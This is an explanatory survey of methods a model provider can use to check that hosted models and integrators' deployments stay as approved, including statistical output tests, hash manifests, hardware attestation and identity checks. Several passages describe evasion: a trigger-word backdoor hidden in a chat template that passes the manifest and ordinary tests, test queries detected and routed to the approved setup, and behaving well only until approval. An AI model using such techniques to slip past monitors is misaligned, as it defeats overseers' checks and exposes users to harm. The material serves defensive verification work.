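*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied two-sample testing to open models, such as Meta's Llama, that are hosted by other companies. These companies can save money by serving a compressed version of a model, and their customers would have trouble noticing. In the test, the hosted model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. These continuations were then compared with the same number from a reference copy.

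The measure of likeness between two continuations, k, is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

MMD = average k within sample 1 + average k within sample 2 − 2 × average k across the samples.

If both samples come from the same source, a continuation resembles the other sample as closely as its own, and the result is near zero. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia.

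Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights. At the most expensive endpoint, the Wikipedia test cost $0.14, and longer tests on coding and general instructions cost $0.83 and $0.93. A flagged endpoint was not necessarily worse, since the size of the discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in how far coding accuracy differed.

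Anyone with enough hardware can produce the reference sample for an open model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model can only compare the service with its past answers. Of the 50 defences the paper reviewed, this kind of test was the only one that let customers check, without the provider's help, whether a service is the one they were promised. A provider checking an integrator is in a similar position to those customers, unless it kept a working copy of the approved configuration.

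Shorter answers make the test cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from short lists of things like numbers, letters or colours. Models have habits here, and each favours certain options. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts for every option with stored counts, using the chi-squared statistic:

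χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

It then combines the five p-values into one. The study covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and every possible substitution of one for another. For the four models whose costs Miao and colleagues analysed, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost $0.003 to $0.048, after a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the stored counts.

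### Reading the probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could pick. Some services return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. These log probabilities contain far more information than the token alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to shrink the test to almost nothing. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the leading candidates. The numbers wobble from one request to the next even when nobody has touched the model, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. The test therefore averages ten replies from each period and computes

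S = (1/n) × sum over tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared. A permutation test turns S into a p-value.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for repeated algebra questions. Log-probability tracking could detect even one step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

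One full comparison uses 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, which cost about 0.03 cents at the prices the study assumed for GPT-4.1. The study's headline figure of $0.14 a year for hourly monitoring is based on one request an hour. At that rate, collecting the ten replies needed after a change takes ten hours, so detecting a change faster would cost more.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they had written to some of the companies about earlier suspicions, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 37 were real. The bigger obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned.

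### Questions on which a model is undecided

A later method needs only the text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, which are prompts that leave a model almost exactly torn between two first tokens. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, explains why these are useful. If the model's internal scores for two tokens differ by δ, and the temperature is T, the first token's share of the choices between them is

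p = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

With a tie, δ is zero and p is one half at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model moves δ to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises to only 51.2%, and the tester would need thousands of answers to notice. At 0.01, p rises to 99.3%, so a prompt that used to produce two answers equally often now almost always produces one, and a few repetitions can reveal the change.

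The tester can find border inputs simply by sending random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and collects three more answers to each at every later check.

With only three answers per prompt, testing a single prompt would raise frequent false alarms, because a model evenly split between two tokens gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. Averaging the differences over five prompts reduces these false alarms. On altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, or about 0.025 cents each. The best alternative that reads only text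 had an AUC of 0.61 at a similar cost.

On live services, Chauvin and colleagues were more cautious and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight changes across 53 endpoints. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

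| Method | What the tester sends | Access needed | Small change it can detect | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 25 passages, about 10 times each | Text and a reference sample | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, over half the time | $0.14 to $0.93 at the dearest endpoint |
| Log-probability tracking, 2025 | The letter "x", 10 times before and 10 after | Log probabilities | One step of fine-tuning | About 0.03 cents |
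| Border inputs, 2026 | 5 prompts, 3 times each | Text, at the lowest temperature | One step of fine-tuning | About 0.025 cents |
| Miao and colleagues, 2026 | 5 multiple-choice questions, 50 times each | Text and stored counts | Replacement by another model | 0.3 to 4.8 cents |

### Testing the product instead of the model

These methods were built to detect changes to a model, and the studies behind the two most sensitive ones measured their accuracy by altering weights. The homework company, however, changed its prompt and filter. To detect that, the provider has to send its questions through the company's product, where the prompt and filter can affect the answers. A homework website is unlikely to return log probabilities or let a visitor set the temperature, so the provider is left with the slower methods that compare text.

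Questions about a chosen subject can reveal a changed system prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ran three experiments. For each, they had GPT-4o write five general questions on a subject such as religion or politics, then collected answers under a neutral system prompt and a slanted one. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared the averages with a permutation test, which was right 95% to 100% of the time. In one experiment they edited Grok 4's published prompt, which is much longer than the others, to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test was right in all 50 trials, but every trial used that same edit.

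A test this sensitive also detects trivial changes. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typing error in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes to settings could make an endpoint fail their test even when it was serving the right model, and the test cannot distinguish these changes from a wrong model. A p-value measures the evidence that something changed, so a person has to judge whether the change is material.

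Cosmetic edits can also make an approved prompt hard to recognise. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 responses to test whether a company could recognise its own prompt inside someone else's product. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers, and recognition on the same model reached an AUC of 0.876. But on one set of short, structured answers, adding a single sentence asking for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. If the homework company added such a sentence, a provider using this method could do little better than guess whether the approved prompt was still in use.

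Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm each day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the moment of change, in which the tester accepts slower detection in return for fewer false alarms. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sends 800 short requests per round and adds up the evidence from successive rounds. It detected a new model, a compressed model and a change of serving software in the next round, but took 18 rounds, or 18 hours at one round an hour, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

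Some of the changes the monitor detects will matter little to a safety reviewer. In December 2025 it flagged a model on the hosting service Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every test round for one model triggered an alert.

### Changes that the questions miss

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a changed deployment passes a test of its outputs. Their benchmark, DIB-Bench, starts with a working deployment and changes one component at a time: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the documents it searches, the supporting software, or the step that edits the model's answers. The original and the six changed versions each did the same 120 tasks, such as choosing a tool or refusing to reveal a secret. With three pairs of models and three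 repetitions, this produced 7,560 scored examples.

Fixed rules, in a standard and a strict version, scored the answers first. Two language models then judged them. The stronger was OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, a small model that is now a generation old.

| Evaluator | Original accepted | Changed versions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 points |
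| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

Acceptance of the changed versions rose from 88.6% with standard rules to 94.1% with the stronger judge. Su and colleagues explain that a stronger judge is better at recognising correct answers, which the changes were designed to preserve. When they asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of the original's answers and 52.6% of those given under a changed prompt, so its flags did not help detect the change.

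The trend is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Both judges were also more lenient towards the original, and the difference between original and changed versions was larger for Qwen3-8B than for the standard rules. More importantly, the evaluators marked each answer on its own, without comparing it with an earlier one. The acceptance rates are a warning against re-verifying a product by checking whether its answers still look good, but they don't measure how well a two-sample test would have detected the same changes.

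The paper's theorem does cover two-sample tests, along with every other method that relies on outputs alone. Let A be the approved deployment, B the changed one, and D the distribution from which the tester draws questions. For a question x, the total variation distance TV(A(x), B(x)) is 0 if the two deployments give every possible answer with the same probability, and 1 if their answers never coincide. Let ε be the average of this distance over the questions in D. Then for any test that uses N questions and their answers,

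|Pr(test flags B) − Pr(test flags A)| ≤ Nε.

One question and its answer can separate A from B by at most ε on average, and N independent questions can separate them by at most Nε. If ε is 0.001 and N is 100, the advantage is at most 0.1, so a test that flags an unchanged product 5% of the time will flag the changed one at most 15% of the time. For example, if the changed product answers one question in a thousand quite differently, the chance that a random list of 100 questions includes such a question is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

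If ε is exactly zero, the advantage is zero whatever N is, and a million questions are no better than one. For any larger ε, a second part of the theorem guarantees that some test will succeed with enough questions. The number that the proof gives is

N = (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ),

where δ is the error rate the tester will tolerate. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 5%, that comes to about 7.4 million questions. Many cases need far fewer. In the one-in-a-thousand example, about 3,000 random questions give a 95% chance of hitting an altered answer. But the tester still has to recognise it, and the guarantee assumes a tester who knows which feature of the answers to count.

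### Aiming the questions

A tester can choose questions instead of drawing them at random, and ε depends on the questions as much as on the change. If the homework company lowers its filter, the answers about photosynthesis will stay the same, but those about self-harm may change completely. Asking only about self-harm might raise ε from 0.001 to 0.5, and a dozen questions could then be enough to detect the change.

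DIB-Bench detected changes where its tasks tested the behaviour that had changed. Under the standard rules, the version with changed tools passed nearly everything except the tasks about choosing a tool, where acceptance fell to 64%. For the version that edited answers after the model had written them, acceptance fell to 44% on tasks about following a policy and to zero on tasks about keeping secrets. A provider often knows which behaviours to test first, because it required the filter in response to particular harms.

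Output tests can miss changes in behaviour that nobody thought to probe. In a further experiment, Su and colleagues altered deployments of three models so that their decisions matched the original's on at least 96.6% of ordinary tasks. On 58 separate questions, they gave harmful answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Comparing component hashes would have revealed the alteration without asking the models any questions.

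The paper offers one of these deployments, whose decisions all matched, as a real case of ε = 0. This slightly overstates the result, because two deployments can make the same decisions in different words or with different probabilities, which puts ε above zero. Log-probability tracking might have detected a difference that the scoring rules ignored, but the study did not try it. The theorem holds either way, but it is unclear how many real changes have no effect on the outputs. Changes to a model's weights rarely have no effect, which is why the letter "x" works as a test question.

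DIB-Bench also tests only models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most of its tasks are synthetic. The pattern was much the same on a public benchmark of tool use, where 99.9% of the changed versions' answers were accepted, compared with 100% of the original's. A large downgrade was easier to detect, with acceptance under the strict rules falling to 38.3% when a model with 1.5 billion parameters replaced one with 7 billion. In another pair, the replacement scored higher than the original, so a provider watching only for falling scores would have missed the change.

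The most important limit is that the researchers designed the changes to preserve the answers. People who make ordinary changes don't have that aim. The homework developer loosened the prompt because users wanted different answers, and a modest list of off-topic questions would probably have exposed the edit in March. The 94.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often honest changes escape notice. It is more relevant to an integrator who wants to deceive the provider, but that integrator could more easily recognise the test questions and send them to the approved configuration. A lone "x" arriving every hour is easy to spot. The provider can vary the wording and timing of its questions and hide them among ordinary traffic, but, as with the file-system mazes, the test works only to the extent that the other side cannot anticipate it.

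The homework helper's move into schools required no deception and is a clear case of ε = 0. The product answers the provider's questions in June exactly as it did in May. Thirteen-year-olds are now asking it questions too, but no list of test questions can reveal that.

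## Can the configuration in use be tied to the one that was checked?

Most of a configuration consists of text, settings and software, and a provider can compare these directly instead of inferring them from a product's answers. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Binding a product to its approved configuration takes four steps:

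1. At approval, the provider and the integrator list the components that the review covered, such as the system prompt, the filter settings and the tool descriptions.
2. They hash each component and store the results in a manifest.
3. While the product is running, software hashes the same components again.
4. If any hash differs from the one in the manifest, the provider refuses the product's requests or flags the product for review.

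Suppose the homework helper's approved system prompt has two lines, "You help adult students with their coursework." and "Only answer questions about the user's assignment." In March the developer changes "assignment" to "interests". Thirteen of the fourteen words stay the same, but the new hash doesn't resemble the old one. If January's hash began with 4be1, March's might begin with 90fc (both values are invented). Comparing the hashes doesn't show how much the text changed, because adding a full stop at the end would have produced an equally different hash.

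If the provider refuses all requests whenever the configuration in use doesn't match the one that was checked, a corrected spelling mistake can shut down the product in the middle of a school term. If it only flags the change, the unchecked configuration stays in use at least until somebody reads the alert. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an intermediate option for models and software that a company is about to deploy. A gate can allow a component, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. It is a position paper, so it has no results on how often people would have to step in.

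The system prompt is the easiest component to check, because the integrator's software usually sends it to the provider with every request. The provider could hash it on arrival and compare the result with the hash of the prompt that was checked before the model starts work. The provider would be checking the same text the model receives, so the prompt couldn't change between the check and its use. Tool descriptions and settings such as temperature often travel in the same request. A filter that runs on the integrator's own servers isn't part of the request, so the provider has to find out about it another way.

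Software can also write the same request in several ways. Changing the order of the fields, the spaces between them, or 1 to 1.0 alters the hash but not the meaning. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an add-on for model services that avoids this problem by converting every request to a standard form before hashing it. The service signs a statement that links each answer to its request. The customer chooses which fields the hash covers, and one option also records which of the chosen fields were absent. Without that record, a program between the customer and the model could add a field that the customer never sent. A provider checking the homework helper would want the same protection, since a newly added tool can matter as much as an altered prompt.

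Many prompts also differ from one user to the next. If the helper's prompt includes the student's name, the course and today's date, almost every request has a new hash. The two companies then have to hash the template, meaning the fixed text with its blanks, and agree on what may fill each blank. A date or one of forty course titles is easy to check, but a blank for "notes about the student" is not, because anyone who can fill it can add new instructions without changing the template's hash. Some products have no template to hash because their developers assemble the prompt from pieces scattered through the code. The developers would need to reorganize those pieces somewhat before anyone could tie the prompt in use to the one that was checked.

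### What the manifest leaves out

DIB-Bench, the benchmark that Su and colleagues used to show how changed deployments pass output tests, also includes a manifest with six entries. They print the one for a deployment whose system prompt they had altered, with the first six characters of each hash:

| Component | What the manifest records | Approved | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version identifier, plus a hash of the software that prepares its input | 6b171a | 6b171a |
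| System prompt | Hash of the complete prompt | c23ca1 | f957c9 |
| Tools | Hash of the tool descriptions and the rules for choosing among them | 077a40 | 077a40 |
| Document search | Hash of the search policy, plus an identifier for the document collection | cb9f5d | cb9f5d |
| Supporting software | Version numbers and a hash of the software package | 2b9d71 | 2b9d71 |
| Editing of answers | Hash of the program that edits them | d728b3 | d728b3 |

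The mismatch points to the system prompt, so a reviewer knows where to look. In the main study, the manifest identified the changed component every time and never flagged the original deployment. This result was almost guaranteed, because Su and colleagues changed only components listed in the manifest. They learned more from four further changes, each tested on 120 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model.

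| Change | On the list? | Manifest check | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | Passed | 33.3% |
| Instruction added to the chat template | No | Passed | 77.5% |
| System prompt reworded | Yes | Failed | 0% |
| Small update to supporting software | Yes | Failed | 0% |

A chat template joins the system prompt and the user's messages into the single text a model reads. Few reviewers would think to ask for it, but an instruction placed there changed more than three quarters of the outputs without changing the manifest. When Su and colleagues repeated the test with other models, changes to components not listed in the manifest altered between 15.8% and 100% of outputs.

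The reworded prompt had the opposite result, failing the check even though every decision stayed the same. A hash can therefore show that something changed, but not whether the change matters. The evidence that the rewording is harmless comes only from the 120 tasks here. The rewording could change decisions on other tasks, a limit that applies to all output testing, so someone still has to read the new prompt.

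A further experiment combined both weaknesses. The researchers had already built a deployment that behaved normally until a question contained a trigger word. The hidden instruction was in the system prompt, so the manifest exposed it. When they moved the instruction to the chat template, the manifest and the decisions on ordinary tasks both matched, but the model gave harmful answers to 86.2% of the questions that contained the trigger. Adding the chat template to the manifest would expose this particular change. Su and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a manifest also state what it covers.

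For an integrator's product, the list can sensibly start from the reasons for approval, which for the homework helper were its prompt, filter and audience. A manifest that covered the prompt and the model but omitted the filter's threshold would have exposed the March prompt edit but missed the April filter change.

The model itself is harder to tie to the one that was checked. Pinning a component means fixing a product to one exact version of it. Tan and colleagues want the evidence about a model attached to a hash of its files rather than to a name or label that someone can later move to different files. That works for open models. An integrator that rents a closed model never holds the files, so it can pin only a dated name and has to rely on the provider's promise that the model behind it stays the same. GPT-4.1 kept its dated name for the whole year in which Facchini's audit results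 shifted.

### Attestation and the time between measurements

DIB-Bench assumes the manifest is accurate. If an integrator computes the hashes on its own servers, it can keep sending the provider January's values no matter what the product is running, so the provider needs evidence that the integrator cannot fabricate.

Remote attestation supplies such evidence with the help of trusted hardware. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) reviews methods for small internet-connected devices. In many of these methods, the verifier sends the device a random number, called a challenge. The device computes a proof from the challenge and the contents of its memory and returns it, and the verifier compares it with the proof that the correct memory would give. Because the challenge is new each time, an infected device can't pass the check by resending a proof it saved while it was clean.

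In symbols, the proof is

H = MAC(K, challenge ‖ program memory),

where ‖ means "followed by" and MAC is a kind of hash that requires a secret key, K. The hardware lets only the attestation code read K, so other software on the device can't forge the result.

This procedure has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap of its own. A proof describes the memory at the moment of measurement, but the device may have been running something else a minute earlier. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. An attacker installs software that reports false readings, leaves it running for most of the billing period, and restores the original just before the scheduled check. Unpredictable checks don't help much, because the request has to reach the device over a network, and the malicious software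 can detect the incoming request and erase itself.

More frequent measurement is expensive. Let C_app be the number of processor cycles that a device spends on its normal work between two measurements, and C_RA the number that each measurement takes. The share left for normal work is

U = C_app / (C_app + C_RA).

To catch every intruder, C_app must be smaller than the number of cycles the fastest one needs to arrive, do its work and leave. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume this takes one million cycles. Measuring just 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second on a typical chip of this kind. U is then less than 22%, so the device would spend almost four fifths of its time on these measurements. If the intruder were faster, U would be even lower.

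Their solution, RATA, keeps a record of when the memory last changed. In the version for devices with a secure clock, it works as follows:

1. A small circuit watches the signals that the processor uses to write to memory.
2. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved location. If software tries to alter that location itself, the chip resets.
3. The reserved location is part of the memory that attestation measures, so the proof H also vouches for the stored time.
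4. The verifier checks that H is correct and that the stored time is earlier than t₀, the start of the period it cares about.

If both conditions hold, nothing has altered the program since t₀, so one measurement covers the whole period. Installing false software and later restoring the original both require writing to memory, so the stored time reveals the attack even though the contents look right.

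Cheap devices rarely have a trustworthy clock, so the other version stores a challenge instead of a time. At the first attestation after any change to memory, the circuit saves the challenge it received in the reserved location. Suppose the verifier sends challenge A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, and the device stores A on Monday. After Wednesday's attestation, the location still holds A if nobody has changed the program, but holds C if someone altered and restored it on Tuesday night. The verifier has a record of when it sent each challenge, so it can determine that the change came after Tuesday's check.

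De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon implemented both versions on a low-cost chip, used software to verify that the circuits met their specification, and found that both needed little extra hardware. RATA can also make attestation faster. If the memory hasn't changed since an earlier measurement, the device usually needs to prove only the stored time instead of measuring everything again.

RATA detects changes rather than preventing them, so that owners can still install updates remotely. An authorised update also changes the stored time, so the verifier must keep its own list of expected updates. A restart changes the stored time too. RATA covers program memory but not data, and its designers assume that nobody tampers with the chip itself.

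### A log that covers the interval

Periodic checks of a deployment configuration can also miss changes made between them. Suppose the provider compares the hash of the homework helper's filter settings on 1 April and 1 July. A developer who lowers the filter on 2 April and restores it on 30 June passes both checks, even though the setting was wrong for almost three months. A log of every change would show both edits, provided nobody can alter the log undetected.

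A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each new entry contains the hash of everything before it:

hashₙ = SHA-256(hashₙ₋₁ ‖ changeₙ).

If someone alters or deletes an old entry, all the later hashes change. Guan uses a similar chain for answers that arrive in pieces, so a customer can tell if a piece is missing or out of order.

The chain protects only entries whose hashes have left the company. If the provider collects the latest hash once a quarter, the developer can rewrite the entries for May and June on the last evening and build a new chain that looks regular. The integrator's software therefore has to send each new hash to the provider, or to an outside record, when the change happens.

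A bigger difficulty is that a configuration log may be incomplete. RATA's circuit sits where every write to memory must pass, but a configuration log contains only the changes that software records in it, and a developer with direct access to the server may be able to bypass it. In May 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's prompt. The parallel with RATA holds only if the product cannot load its prompt or settings from anywhere but the log. An integrator could build its product this way, and a provider that hosts the settings could enforce the restriction.

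*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that signs and logs individual tool calls. Before an agent uses a tool, the software writes a structured record of the request, the tool, the permitted scope and the time. It checks the record against policy rules, converts it to a standard form and signs it. If the record breaks a rule, the tool doesn't run. Accepted records go into a log built as a tree of hashes, which lets an auditor confirm that an entry is present without reading the rest.

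In tests with up to 50,000 records, the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed or policy-violating records, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. The time stamp prevents an attacker from reusing an old approval, which a signature alone would allow. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that the signing keys stay secret and that no attacker controls the model's software or the verification server. An integrator that signs its own records controls the keys, the software and the server, so this system is better suited to protecting an honest integrator from outsiders than to checking a dishonest one.

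### Proof that a filter ran

Larger servers offer a form of attestation, based on trusted execution environments, that could apply to an integrator's safeguards. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer where a program runs without interference from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware or the cloud company's security layer hashes it and can later sign a statement that includes the hash.

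Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use such an environment to show that a particular filter was in operation when an agent produced an answer. The filter, with its configuration, is part of an open-source program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The environment hashes this program first, and the developer then loads the agent, whose prompt and design can stay secret. For each answer, the program obtains a signed statement with two main parts:

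- m, the hash of the program that contains the filter;
- d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's question and r is the answer.

A user can compute the expected m from the published code and the expected d from the conversation. If both match the statement and its signature is valid, the answer came through the stated filter. Each statement covers one answer, so there is no gap between measurements like the one RATA had to cover.

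The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a rented Amazon server. They changed a line of the filter's code ten times and altered the signed statement and the answer a hundred times each, and verification caught every change. Running inside the sealed environment made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average time to generate an answer rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing the signed statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five thousandths of a second.

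The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest ordinary server that could run the agent, because the sealed environment has to hold all its software in memory. That multiple overstates the burden for most businesses, since the hourly price is still low and they pay model fees on top of it with either server.

Jin and colleagues insist that a proof of this kind is not a proof of safety. One filter they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Because the filter's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. If the developer is allowed to load executable code, the agent could also attack the program around it, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts.

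Part of the filter may also lie outside the sealed area. In the experiment, the program called Llama Guard over the internet on another company's servers. The signed statement shows that the program made the call, but not that the right model answered. The tests by Gao and colleagues had already shown that hosted copies of Llama do not always match Meta's originals. Guan acknowledges a similar limit in AEX, whose signatures can't prove which model weights a service used or that it added no hidden prompt.

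For the homework helper, the method would have caught only one of the three changes, the weaker filter setting in April, because it would have altered m. It would have missed the new prompt in March because the prompt belongs to the agent, which the environment never measures, so the proofs would have remained valid. A provider that receives the prompt with every request could detect that change itself by comparing hashes. Neither method would have detected the change involving the schools.

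### Users have no hash

A deployment's user base changes every day as people join and leave. A child may use an adult's account through a shared password, and the integrator may not know who is typing. A manifest can include the integrator's statement that its users are adults, but the hash of that statement stays the same even if the users change. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mainly from what people ask, when they ask it, and who holds the accounts.

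Such evidence can be weak for each user and still useful for the whole. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of conversations with children and 5% of those with adults (both figures are invented). While everybody is an adult, it flags 5% of the helper's traffic. If the schools bring the share of conversations with children to 30%, the flagged share rises to

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 5% = 21.5%.

The provider's staff could not miss that. If only 2% of conversations involve children, the share of conversations flagged rises to 6.1%, and four out of five of those flagged are with adults. A new course or the start of term might also explain a rise of that size. The method would probably have detected the contract with the schools within days, but it would be of little use for spotting a few younger siblings using the system.

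Other changes in the traffic could support the same conclusion, such as a surge during school hours or many questions from one textbook. Each also has innocent explanations, so these changes give the provider a reason to ask the integrator about them, but hardly grounds to cut it off.

Identity documents are stronger evidence, but they cover fewer people. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic may ask users of its own chatbot to confirm their age or identity "in certain circumstances". But the pupils have accounts with the homework company, not the provider. The provider can verify the person who signed the contract, but that check won't reveal that thirteen-year-olds have since started using the product.

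Identity checks matter most when a provider relaxes its safeguards for selected customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity, and their rules show how far a check on the account holder can be kept up to date.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to its models with fewer refusals. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their work. The programme's instructions set no date for repeating these steps. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for ID when people use certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks", but that document gives no timetable either.

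Anthropic relies more on conditions that its software can test continuously. The two higher levels of access allow at most 75 and 25 users, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces (the separate areas into which it divides its account) lose the special access until it is back under the limit. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an approval applies only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. At the lowest level, access keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme will no longer accept them at all. A stolen seven-day key works for a week at most, which limits one kind of exposure window even if nobody discovers the theft.

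OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, repeats its identity check after particular events. Individual members must keep a strict login setting switched on and register a physical security key. OpenAI withdraws access from those who stop meeting these conditions, and considers restoring it only after they verify their identity again. The company also found a fault in its own verification process, removed the affected accounts from one level of the programme and asked their holders to reapply. Those accounts needed a new check because the original was unsound, whether or not anything about the customers had changed.

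The contract terms in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of the application page, require business customers to tell OpenAI about any material change to their answers on the application form. Failing to do so is a material breach of contract. OpenAI may also demand new documents before it lets access continue. These terms cover facts that no hash could capture, such as the customer's plans, but they work only if the customer notices the change and is willing to report it.

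Access for biology works similarly at the point of entry. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a programme that requires organisations to give information about themselves and their proposed uses. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is working with the US government to set up access to its Mythos models for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants. It is unclear whether either company will recheck participants it has already admitted.

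Banks, which have to know who their customers are, generally review customer records both on a schedule and in response to events. They review high-risk customers more often, and they bring a review forward when a customer's circumstances or transactions change unexpectedly. Scheduled reviews catch customers who never report anything and do nothing conspicuous. An AI provider could also schedule reviews, although an updated copy of a company director's passport would provide little information about who uses the company's product.

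Anthropic's cybersecurity programme deals with that last problem by limiting which products it approves. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and each service the organisation offers to customers needs a separate application explaining how the service runs and what customers receive. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the organisation's staff operate the model, and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts, as the homework helper's students do.

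## What does continuous verification guarantee that a one-off check does not?

A one-off check supports a claim about a configuration on the day of the check. Suppose that in January the provider sends the homework helper 299 requests for self-harm instructions, and the product refuses all of them. If it really failed on 1% of such requests or more, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, gives the general rule. After n trials without a failure, and with confidence c, the failure rate is at most

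1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures. The extra trials make the claim about January more precise, but they don't extend it to April, when somebody turns the filter down.

### Harm that a stricter test cannot prevent

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm can follow an approval that nobody revisits. In the model, an evaluator tests a system and then approves it. The approval is permanent, the party under test can see when it arrives, and nobody inspects what happens afterwards. A party that intends harm behaves exactly like an honest one until the approval, and then starts. Some carmakers did much the same with defeat devices, which made cars conform during emissions tests and pollute on the road. Such a party can cause an expected number of extra harmful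 events of at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ).

- H is the number of uses that the approval allows without inspection.
- v is the chance that one use causes a harmful event once the party has begun to misbehave.
- p is the same chance for an honest product, and is smaller than v.
- 1 − γ is the lowest chance, under the evaluator's rules, that an honest product gets approved.

For example, a product might have 1,000 uninspected uses and break the rules in 5% of its answers if it is honest and 10% if it is dishonest. If honest products pass at least 95% of the time, the bound is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5 extra violations, where 0.05 is the difference between the two violation rates.

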